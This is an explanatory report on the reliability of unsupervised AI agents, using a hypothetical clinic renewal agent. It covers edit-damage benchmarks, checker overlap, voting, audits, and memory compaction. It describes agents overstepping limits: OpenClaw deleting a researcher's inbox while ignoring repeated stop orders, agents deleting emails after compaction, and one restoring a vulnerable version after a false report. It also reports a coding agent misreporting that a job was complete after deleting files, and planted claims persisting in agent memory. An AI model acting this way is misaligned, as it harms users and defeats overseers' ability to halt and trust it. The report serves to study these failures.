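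METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included two tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful and that the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. But METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

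Those two accounts of the designs are compatible if a design can pass METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to use. In that case, the models improved substantially in a year but still didn't produce anything METR wanted. The ratings come from a small group of specialists judging work in their own field, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. METR has used related material to assess new models before release, including a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that was one of five tasks in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

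A related test, in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), measures the gap between models and people in judging research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had strong preferences, and a model has to pick the one they preferred. Other researchers would agree with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

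With only 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from about 50% to 70%, so its result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The human figure comes from pairs chosen because people felt strongly about them, and people would probably agree less on ordinary pairs. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, which may do better.

Renewing a prescription takes much less originality than designing a test or choosing a research project, so these results don't show that an agent would judge renewals badly. The clinics could measure how well it judges them directly with a script concordance test, a method from medical education. Each question describes a patient and a possible decision, adds one new fact, and asks how much that fact strengthens or weakens the case for the decision. Answers chosen by more members of an expert panel earn more credit, so the test can include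 cases on which experts disagree.

Such a test would also show the managers where their failure rate has no clear meaning. If four out of ten pharmacists would refuse a renewal that the other six would approve, the clinics can't count either decision as an error without first choosing a standard. They could write a rule for such cases or send them to the patient's own doctor, and apply the limit of one in 10,000 only to renewals the experts agree on.

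## Finding errors when no person checks the output

An agent can pass a case to a person only if something suggests there might be an error. Silent errors give no such sign, because the output looks finished. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much silent damage language models do when they edit documents repeatedly.

### How much models damage the documents they edit

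The DELEGATE-52 benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 fields, from accounting and Python programming to crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document, five to ten editing tasks and some related files that the model doesn't need. To measure damage without a reference answer, the benchmark pairs every edit with its reverse. In one accounting task, the model splits a charity's ledger into a file for each category of expense. Then, in a fresh session with no indication that it is reversing an earlier edit, it merges the files into one ledger in date order. If it does both jobs perfectly, the result matches the original. Each run chains ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, with no corrections in between.

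A program written for each field then scores how much of the original content remains. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while writing 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't affect it.

The 19 models lost half the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. Laban and colleagues called a model "ready" for a field if it preserved at least 98% of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for 11 of the 52 fields. Python was the only field for which most models were ready.

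About 80% of the damage came from sudden large failures, round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one of these failures in 38% of its runs, so a few clean edits are weak evidence that the next one will be clean. Weaker models mostly deleted content, but the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to notice. If the invented clinics' renewal agent changed a dose in a patient's medication list, the list would still look complete.

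When the researchers gave four OpenAI models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code, all four did worse, by six points on average. In VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*, Laban explains that models can't reliably write programs on the spot for so many kinds of file, so they rewrite whole files instead. He recommends tools made for one field, such as a function that moves an entry within a ledger.

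### Objections to the test

Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test. It adds that the agent design was much simpler than those in commercial products, which can use verification steps and specialised tools to limit the damage. It gives no measurements of such products, and Microsoft sells some of them, but the objection is reasonable because few documents go through 20 complete reworkings without anyone looking at them.

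Other features of the test make the models look better than they would in use. The documents were short, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 91% to 60% as document length rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A round trip can also hide an error. If the model puts a train ticket in the food file, merging the files by date can still restore the original ledger.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models than those tested, so the 25% loss describes the best systems of early 2026. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, in versions released 16 months apart, and Laban expects near-perfect scores soon if that continues. A related benchmark, Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, covers newer models. It runs complete coding agents through 196 checkpoints in 36 problems and tracks how the quality of their code declines. GPT-6 Astra and Claude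 Opus 5.5 solved 14% to 16% of the checkpoints on its strict measure and 66% to 74% on its core measure. Those scores aren't comparable with DELEGATE-52's, but they give little reason to think that newer models in complete agents no longer need checking.

### What a checker leaves behind

Suppose the hypothetical renewal agent gets 1% of its 1,000 daily decisions wrong, and every wrong decision is a serious error. That makes ten a day, which is 100 times the clinics' limit. A checker that catches 90% of them misses one a day. If it also raises a false alarm on 2% of the 990 correct decisions, it flags about 20 of those. Staff would review 29 renewals a day, nine of them wrong, which would take about an hour instead of the 33 hours needed to check all 1,000.

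A second checker, just as good and with unrelated weaknesses, would catch 90% of what remained and leave 0.1 errors a day. That is one in 10,000, exactly the clinics' limit. But the two checkers may have some of the same blind spots. If *s* is the share of the first checker's missed errors that the second can't catch either, and *c* is the second's catch rate on the others, then:

errors left = errors the first checker missed × (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*))

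| Checkers | Errors left per day | Error rate | Right decisions flagged per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| Two, independent | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 39 |
| Two, sharing half their blind spots | 0.55 | 1 in 1,800 | Up to 39 |
| Three, all sharing that same half | 0.505 | 1 in 2,000 | Up to 58 |

Two checkers that share half their blind spots miss more than five times as many errors as the limit allows. A third checker with the same shared blind spots catches almost none of the errors they miss and adds more false alarms. Even if the two checkers shared only one in nine of their blind spots, they would let through twice as many errors as independent checkers.

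False alarms can also create errors if the agent responds to them itself. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines how agents damage correct work when someone wrongly tells them that it contains a mistake. In one case, the model Grok 4.5 read a false report that a software upgrade had caused a failure, along with an instruction to restore the old version. The upgrade had fixed a critical security flaw. When the model ran in the agent program Claude Code, it found the conflict with the security requirements and changed nothing, but in another program, OpenCode, it restored the vulnerable version and rewrote the standing procedure based on the false report.

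This is a single case, chosen to show the contrast. But if the renewal agent accepted one in ten of the 20 daily false alarms, it would make two new errors a day, twice as many as remained after the checker's review. It is safer to hold a flagged renewal until a person has checked it.

### Asking the agent to review its own work

The cheapest way to check an agent's output is to have the agent do it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how well models correct errors in their own output with how well they correct the same errors in text from outside. On average, they did 64.5% worse on their own output. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap was 41.4%. With the average gap, a model that would catch 90% of the errors in someone else's renewals would catch only about 32% of its own, so about seven of the ten daily errors would get through.

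The benchmark paper attributes the gap to training text that contains few examples of writers correcting themselves. When testers forced a model to write a word that introduces a correction, it regained its ability to correct errors, so it had the knowledge but hadn't applied it. A developer can use that knowledge by giving the output to a fresh session as if it were unfamiliar work. Developers have also trained newer models to check their reasoning, which may narrow the gap.

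*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates self-correction into detecting that something is wrong, locating the error and fixing it. The clinics need only detection, since a doctor can locate and fix the error. In the paper's experiments, GPT-3.5 and a version of Claude corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger model from DeepSeek. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Three models are too few to establish this, but if it is true, a system's measured rate of catching its own errors could fall when the supplier upgrades to a stronger model.

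Self-review works best on slips, such as a skipped rule or an arithmetic mistake, and is much weaker when the agent has a false belief. For example, an agent that has the wrong maximum dose for a drug will approve the overdose again when it reviews the prescription for renewal.

### Asking a different model

Another company's model might not have the same false belief. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much errors differ between models. They used two public sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and the other 71, and had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions.

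In the set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time. In the larger set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. More accurate models may therefore be worse at catching each other's errors than their individual scores suggest.

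The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the share of blind spots they have in common. To find how many of the agent's errors a checker would miss, the clinics would also need to know how often the checker is wrong on the cases the agent gets wrong. Suppose the checker decides each case itself and raises an alarm if its answer differs from the agent's. If it is wrong on 30% of the cases the agent gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the agent on 60% of those, it misses 18% of the agent's errors. If there are only two possible answers, such as renew or refuse, two wrong answers always match, so it misses all 30%.

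Kim and colleagues also used models as judges of other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers they didn't know as wrong. A weak model checking a stronger agent would therefore miss some errors and reject good work. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each pair of model and judge against known answers.

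A second model also catches some kinds of error better than others. Anthropic's classifier stopped 89% of clearly dangerous commands, close to the 90% assumed above. But when Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge how closely edited documents matched the originals, its ratings accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in their own scores. The clinics can reduce shared errors by giving the checker different evidence. If it reads the laboratory's original report instead of the agent's summary, it can catch a blood result that the agent copied wrongly.

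### What happened with 27 independent programs

Engineers hoped that separately written versions of a program would make independent errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, a system runs several such versions and acts on the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the experiment that Butler and Finelli cited when arguing against the assumption that these versions fail independently.

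Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a small anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

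Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the corner point in the middle. Knight and Leveson did not blame either error on the specification. Programs may share faults because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or because testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

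Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. The original paper covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and it concluded only that redundant versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) likewise treats the benefit of redundancy as depending on how independently the versions fail.

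Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with them again. Copies of one model have even more in common than students at two universities do. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by looking for ways redundant parts could fail together and changing the designs to prevent it.

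### How voting completed a million steps

Voting can still work extremely well on the right kind of task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models working alone succeeded with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

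Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. The call received a written strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and nothing else. The system asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has a probability *p* on each vote and competes with one wrong answer, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, then:

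chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If the model errs once in 1,000 votes, roughly its rate in shorter replies, and a move needs a three-vote lead to win, the wrong move wins about once in a billion times. Voting therefore raises the chance of finishing all the moves without an error from almost zero to 99.9%. It also remains practical for longer tasks, because the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

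The system also discarded any reply that was too long or had the wrong format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. The full run finished without an error, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

This success depended on conditions that most high-stakes work doesn't meet. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work out what to do. Each step had one right answer, so a program could check whether votes matched exactly. The position of the disks contained all the relevant facts, and the system settled each move before making it. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary code can also solve the puzzle.

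Most importantly, the right answer has to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. Suppose the renewal agent misreads one kind of record 80% of the time. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right one would win only once in 65 attempts, so voting would make a bad result almost certain. Voting can't remove errors that the agent makes consistently. If five of its ten daily errors are random and it makes the other five every time it sees the record, voting can remove nearly all of the random ones, but the other five will remain however many votes the agent casts.

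### Checks that don't need a model

Mechanical checks compare the output with something fixed, so they don't share a model's false beliefs unless someone builds those beliefs in.

A software test catches wrong results only for the inputs it tries, as the silent errors in the Python study showed. A formal proof covers every input the specification allows. It would probably have exposed the forgotten straight-line case, but it can't reveal that the specification is wrong. Reconciliation compares two records that should agree, such as a ledger and a bank statement. It catches missing and altered amounts but not a payment in the wrong category, because the totals are still correct. The clinics could reconcile the tablets prescribed each day with those dispensed. This would reveal a lost or duplicated renewal but not a drug that was wrong in both records.

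A check also has to catch the kinds of errors the agent makes. In IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows*, a data scientist recommends counting the words in documents that shouldn't change. That would catch the deletions typical of weaker models, but it would miss an altered dose, which leaves the word count the same.

Developers can also design actions so that errors stop the work instead of going unnoticed. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) compared ways of applying 640 code edits to 224 real Python files. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace either matched or failed visibly, and never silently changed the wrong place. When edits gave line numbers instead, shifting the file's contents by one line made them silently corrupt 99.1% of files. Accepting approximate matches reintroduced silent errors, in 2.3% of single edits and up to 39% of edits with several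 parts.

The renewal agent's tool could follow the same principle by requiring each edit to name the drug and its current dose. An instruction to change metformin from 500 mg to 850 mg would then fail if the list didn't contain metformin at 500 mg, whereas an instruction to change line 7 to 850 mg would alter the wrong drug if someone had added a line above it. The check would still accept 850 mg even if that was the wrong dose for the patient.

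### Audits and planted errors

Pharmacists who audit a random sample can find kinds of error that nobody thought to write a check for. But if they examine 50 of the day's 1,000 decisions, they have only a 5% chance of seeing any particular error. If the agent made serious errors at exactly the clinics' limit, the audit would find one about every 200 days. The audit works better on common faults. A fault that affects ten patients a day has about a 40% chance of appearing in each day's sample, so the pharmacists would typically find it within two or three days, after 20 or 30 wrong renewals.

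Audits should include decisions that every checker approved, since errors that all the checkers miss appear only there. Waiting for such errors is slow, so the clinics could plant known errors among the renewals, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, and block them from reaching patients. By the rule of three, if one checker catches all 30 planted errors, the managers can be 95% confident that it catches at least about 90% of errors like them. If at least one of two checkers catches each of 300 planted errors, the managers can be equally confident that the pair misses at most about 1%. For an agent that is wrong 1% of the time, that meets the limit of one in 10,000, and the managers don't have to assume that the checkers are independent.

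The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. If staff invent obvious mistakes, such as a dose a hundred times too high, the checkers will look better than they are. Real errors from earlier audits would make a harder test, but they would still leave out kinds of error nobody has found.

### Reversing an action

Being able to undo an action limits the harm from an error once another check has found it. In DELEGATE-52, models that tried to reverse their own edits damaged the documents further, which is a reason not to leave the undoing to the agent. Restoring a copy saved before each change is more dependable, but it also removes every correct change made since. The clinics would need to record each change separately to reverse a wrong dose from Monday without losing Tuesday's new allergy warning.

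Restoring a saved copy cannot undo some effects. The clinics can cancel a renewal until the pharmacy hands over the tablets, and after that they can only phone the patient. Holding each renewal for a day would give slower checks, such as the evening's reconciliation, time to finish. Patients with a week of tablets left could wait that long, but those who had run out would need a different arrangement.

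## Keeping instructions and facts over months of work

An agent can also go wrong by losing an instruction it used to follow. If a manager in the invented clinics tells the renewal agent in January to stop renewing a certain sedative, the agent must still obey in June, about 150,000 renewals later. Most language models can't do this by default. Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters (its weights) before release, and the model retains nothing from one call to the next. Whatever the agent seems to remember is text that ordinary software has stored and passed back to the model.

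### The context window

The simplest place for that text is the context window, which is all the text a model can take into account at once. Several leading models accept about a million tokens. Models usually follow a rule that is in the window. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on requests that a standing rule forbade, and none broke the rule while it was still in the window.

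Long contexts are expensive because the software passes the whole text back to the model at every step. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier research showing that models can overlook facts in the middle of a long text. The context window also fills up. If each renewal added 3,000 tokens of records and tool results, a million-token window would last the hypothetical agent eight hours.

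The clinics could avoid this by starting a new session for each patient, with the standing rules at the top. That is probably the best design for short, separate decisions. But the agent would then lose information from the previous day, such as a laboratory's warning that a batch of blood results was wrong, unless another form of memory supplied it. And a job that takes days can't restart every few minutes.

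### Summaries, and the deleted inbox

When a session nears the limit of the context window, most agent software uses compaction. It has a model summarise the work so far, discards the full text and continues from the summary. This takes only one extra model call, but the summary may omit an instruction.

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had deleted her email without permission (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction at that point.

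Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then told it to stop, then repeated that in capital letters. It kept running commands to clear out old messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes there.

Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported the same sequence of events for Fortune. The accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox, the agent's message mentions hundreds of emails, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. All of them rely on what Yue posted, and she was unsure of the full cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had removed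 every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one.

Afterwards Yue asked whether the agent remembered her rule. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, it replied that it did and that it had violated the rule. Her question had just restated the rule, so the reply is no evidence of what the model had in its context while it was deleting, and it doesn't contradict her explanation. The agent then wrote the rule into a file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that rules in this file survive compaction, while rules given in chat may not. It adds that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop", which Yue's messages in the screenshot didn't match.

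The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the weeks of success on it were no evidence of how the agent would behave afterwards. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation with an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it received a scripted message to continue that did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

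The summary had kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the rule straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one example, the summary had also changed the job from suggesting deletions to making them, so a restated rule would conflict with a false account of the task.

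### How often summaries lose rules

Wang and colleagues also inserted rules into long conversations, research sessions and records of tool use. The summaries kept 17% of the rules on average. Most of the summarising models were small, and the researchers usually stated each rule once, at the start. The summaries kept rules more often when they appeared near the end or when the user called them important.

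Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on rebuilding a program from scratch. The instructions included three rules against cheating, which banned copying the original, using the internet and submitting work derived from the original. The models were explicitly told to keep constraints in their summaries, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

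On average, the first summary kept about 69% of the rules, and about 36% survived ten compactions. If each summary had kept 69% of what remained, less than 3% would have survived. The difference could arise because some models keep nearly every rule while others lose them at once. A similar mixture could explain the falling hazard rates on long tasks. The clinics would therefore need to test their own model rather than rely on an average.

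The quality of the work barely changed when agents lost the rules. For the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to judge, scores were about the same whether compaction came early or late. An agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but a rule about what it must not do may exist only in the conversation. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' descriptions of what to build, 36% of their instructions on how to work, and 37% of their instructions on what to leave alone. A clinic that judged its agent only by its finished work could miss the loss of a safety rule.

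Whether a model keeps following a rule after its session is compacted depends heavily on where the rule is stored. Chen gave models the same rules through different channels and then compacted the session. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the software kept intact. They rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry loaded into the conversation. In a separate test of repeated compaction, violations rose from zero to 78% after four rounds. Chen's summaries were deliberately short, so ordinary ones should do better. Summaries of up to 300 words kept the rule 88% of the time, compared with 23% for those of up to 15 words.

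In Chen's remedy, called pinning, the software copies the rule back word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens, and the models broke no rules in 189 trials. In a further test, they still completed 99% of permitted actions. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any standing instruction into a separate list, which preserved more than 90% of the rules.

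By the rule of three, after 189 trials without a violation, the true violation rate on forbidden requests could still be as high as about 1.6%. If one renewal request in 100 were for the banned sedative, that rate would produce 1.6 wrong renewals in 10,000 requests, which is over the clinics' limit before counting any other error. A rule this simple belongs in a fixed program that rejects the drug by name. Pinning is more useful for instructions that need some interpretation, such as a request to be careful with patients who have recently left hospital.

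### External stores

An agent can also save notes and records outside its context window, in files or a database. When a case arrives, the software searches the store and adds the matching entries to the text the model reads. Storage is cheap and practically unlimited, but searching it and keeping it in order take work.

The agent also has to make good use of what it saved. In one setup, Salle and colleagues copied the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. No model did measurably better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's average score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

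Outdated entries in an agent's memory can do more harm than missing ones. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which earlier facts were later reversed. After the reversals, agents whose memory stores only added entries did worse than agents with no memory, while those whose stores revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. Suppose a note from January gives a patient's safe dose of metformin, and a note from April lowers it because her kidneys have deteriorated. Unless the April note cancels the January one, a search could return only the January note and lead the agent to prescribe too much.

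A store can also preserve something an outsider planted. A patient might write that his doctor has agreed to double his opioid dose. If the agent saves this as a fact about the patient, every later session will start from it. Routine merging of notes makes the problem worse, because the software tends to keep the claim and drop the limits its source placed on its use. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Labelling each entry with how much authority it carried eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

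### The weights

Further training can put information into the model's weights, so that it affects behaviour without taking up space in the window. The developer has to prepare examples, run the training and test the result. The typical failure is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages old skills because the same weights serve many purposes. A model trained intensively on the clinics' new kidney rules might become worse at reading dates. Mixing older examples into the training reduces the damage but doesn't rule it out. Mistakes are also harder to correct than they are in a file, because staff can't find and delete a single fact in the weights.

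The norms that a model does learn in training are durable. Chen compared arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, with safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the policies and by only 6 for the norms. The renewal agent would probably keep its general reluctance to supply a lethal dose but lose the specific order about the sedative.

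### What developers supply

Developers of long-running agents mostly ship tools for managing text. Salle and colleagues, citing Anthropic's documentation, describe functions that summarise a session or clear old tool results and reasoning. Anthropic reported that clearing tool results alone improved its agent's score on an internal search test by 29%. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, uses a prompt to get a handoff summary for another model. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt, which requests "important context, constraints, or user preferences". The prompt in the rebuilding experiment made much the same request, so the request alone is weak protection. Microsoft's Agent Framework preserves system messages during compaction, according to Chen, but this doesn't protect an instruction that a user gives halfway through a session.

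Clearing old tool results is the safer first step, because it shortens the text without rewriting anyone's instructions. On a set of real software problems, AI systems that replaced old results with placeholders solved as many problems as those that used summaries, at lower cost. In a long enough session, the text will still grow too long, because instructions and replies also accumulate.

### What memory tests measure

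LongMemEval asks questions about a user's past chats with an assistant to test whether a system can find a fact, combine facts from several sessions, reason about dates, use the latest version of a fact that has changed, and decline to answer when the chats don't contain the answer. MemoryAgentBench feeds long texts to an agent in pieces and tests retrieval, learning from examples, understanding of the whole text and selective forgetting. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) uses records of earlier web tasks instead of chats. It passes these records through a memory system, then gives a limited amount of what the system retrieves to a fixed model, which has to answer a question.

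| Test | Material to remember | Length in tokens | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | Chats between a user and an assistant | 115,000 to 1.5 million | 500 |
| MemoryAgentBench | Mixed long texts | 285,000 | 2,071 |
| LongMemEval-V2 | Records of web agents' past work | 25 million to 115 million | 451 |

A model with a million-token window can read the shorter LongMemEval histories whole, so a high score on them may show that it reads well but give little evidence of how well it stores information. The new version is at least 25 times as long as that window, so the model can't read it whole.

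Good recall doesn't guarantee good decisions either. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (March 2026) reports that models with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo, a test of recall from long conversations, scored only 40% to 60% on MemoryArena. There, agents browse websites, make plans and solve formal problems, and later parts of a task depend on what they learned in earlier ones. LoCoMo's conversations are at most about 16,000 tokens long, so part of the drop may come from harder tasks rather than memory. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

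Two other recent tests come closer to what the clinics need. Memora, in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), checks that answers don't use facts the user has since withdrawn. MERIT, in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), scores what an agent does in a simulated world rather than what it says, and its hardest tasks check whether the agent acts on the latest value. An agent that can recite a patient's new dose but prescribes the old one would fail a task of this kind.

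### Whether notes are enough

Months in a job give people more than a file of notes. Researchers disagree about whether an agent can get the same benefit from stored text or needs continual learning, in which experience keeps changing the model's weights.

The case for notes is that they already work for much of what agents do, and the failures found so far are easy to fix. GPT-5.4's scores didn't fall even in runs with 16 or more compactions. Pinned rules survived, and revoking old entries kept memory accurate. Compaction did the most harm to GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model that Salle and colleagues tested, so the problem may shrink as models improve. They caution that that model's smaller context window or different training could also be responsible.

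Supporters of continual learning can answer that a note helps only if someone can put the lesson into words, the search finds the note and the model acts on it. An experienced pharmacist may sense that a request is odd without being able to state the rule, so the rule can't be written in a file. The weak MemoryArena scores and the unused history file suggest that even written lessons often go unused. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that memory in many agents is "either nonexistent or fragile". Chen's results add some support, since trained norms survived compaction far better than written policies. However, developers instilled those norms before release, and the model did not learn them on the job.

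Some developers combine the two. Salle and colleagues report that Cursor, which makes programming tools, uses reinforcement learning to train its Composer model to summarise its own work. The general skill of keeping notes goes into the weights, while the details of each job stay in text. This could fix poor summaries, but it wouldn't give the agent the pharmacist's unspoken sense of what is odd.

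For unsupervised work, notes are easier to test than changes to the agent's weights. Each change to the weights restarts the count of error-free decisions, so if the clinics' supplier retrained the agent every night, no version would be in use long enough for anyone to show that it met the limit. A new note also changes the agent's behaviour, but staff can read it, run the same stored cases with and without it, and delete it if the results are worse. So the clinics should keep in text whatever they can write down, and accept changes to the weights only in occasional batches that they test in full. The agent will learn more slowly than it could as a result.

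### Testing whether a rule survives

A clinic can measure how well its agent retains instructions by testing a copy of it with simulated tools. Early in the session, the tester states a rule once, in a manager's words, such as that the agent must not renew a certain sedative. The tester then feeds in stored records until the context window fills and the software compacts it, repeating this as many times as it would happen in service. Finally, the tester sends an ordinary request for the sedative to see whether the agent still follows the rule.

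The tester should look at what the agent does, because asking whether it remembers the rule would put the rule back in its context. The tester should also run the same request without the rule, because if the agent refuses the sedative anyway, a refusal isn't evidence that it kept the rule. Another run, with the rule but no compaction, checks that the agent obeys the rule at all. The tester should end with a request for a permitted renewal, to check that the agent hasn't started refusing everything.

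Making the software compact after 10,000 tokens instead of 800,000 would save time, but it would make the agent look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues found that summaries of short sessions kept far more rules, about 90% in one setting.

The risk of losing a rule grows with repeated compactions. A rule with a 99% chance of surviving each compaction has only about a 61% chance of surviving 50. An agent that fills its window every eight hours reaches 50 compactions in 17 days. A rule given to that agent in January has a 1% chance of still being there in June, after about 450 compactions. If a tester ran 300 trials of a single compaction and the rule survived every time, this would show only that its chance of surviving each compaction is at least about 99%. Each trial therefore has to include the full number of compactions, unless the software restores the original rule after every one.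 In that case losses can't build up, and the tester can concentrate on whether the agent obeys the rule.

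## Staying stable and within bounds in open environments

A tester who checks whether a rule holds over months of use still chooses everything that happens in the test, which nobody can do in live use. The laboratory at the invented clinics might start reporting kidney results in a different unit in the same week that a flu outbreak changes which drugs people ask for. A patient might answer a question about his dose by reading from the wrong box. Rabanser and colleagues' robustness tests cover a few changes of this sort, such as new wording and data formats, but only one kind at a time.

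Other software also reacts to what the agent does. Suppose the renewal agent moves patients to drug B whenever drug A runs short, and a separate ordering program buys whatever sold the week before. Both systems work as designed, but sales of A fall, so the program orders less of it, the shortage lasts longer, and the agent moves more patients to B.

Small errors can grow too, because the agent bases each step on its record of earlier steps. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a coding agent that moved a user's files one by one into a folder that didn't exist, which deleted them. It then checked the original folder, found it empty and reported that this part of the job was complete.

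An agent working alone in these conditions has to remain competent when things change, resist manipulation, and stay within its authorised scope, meaning the actions and systems its owner has allowed. If the laboratory database goes down, a competent agent looks for the blood result in another permitted source. An agent that accepts a result a patient has made up is open to manipulation. One that uses a doctor's password to enter the hospital's system has exceeded its scope, even if the result is correct and the renewal is safe. A low rate of wrong renewals is therefore weak evidence that the agent stays within its scope.

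### A simulated year in business

Some of the longest tests of competence put an agent in charge of a small business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark, made by the startup Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. The second version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The agent's score is the money it has at the end.

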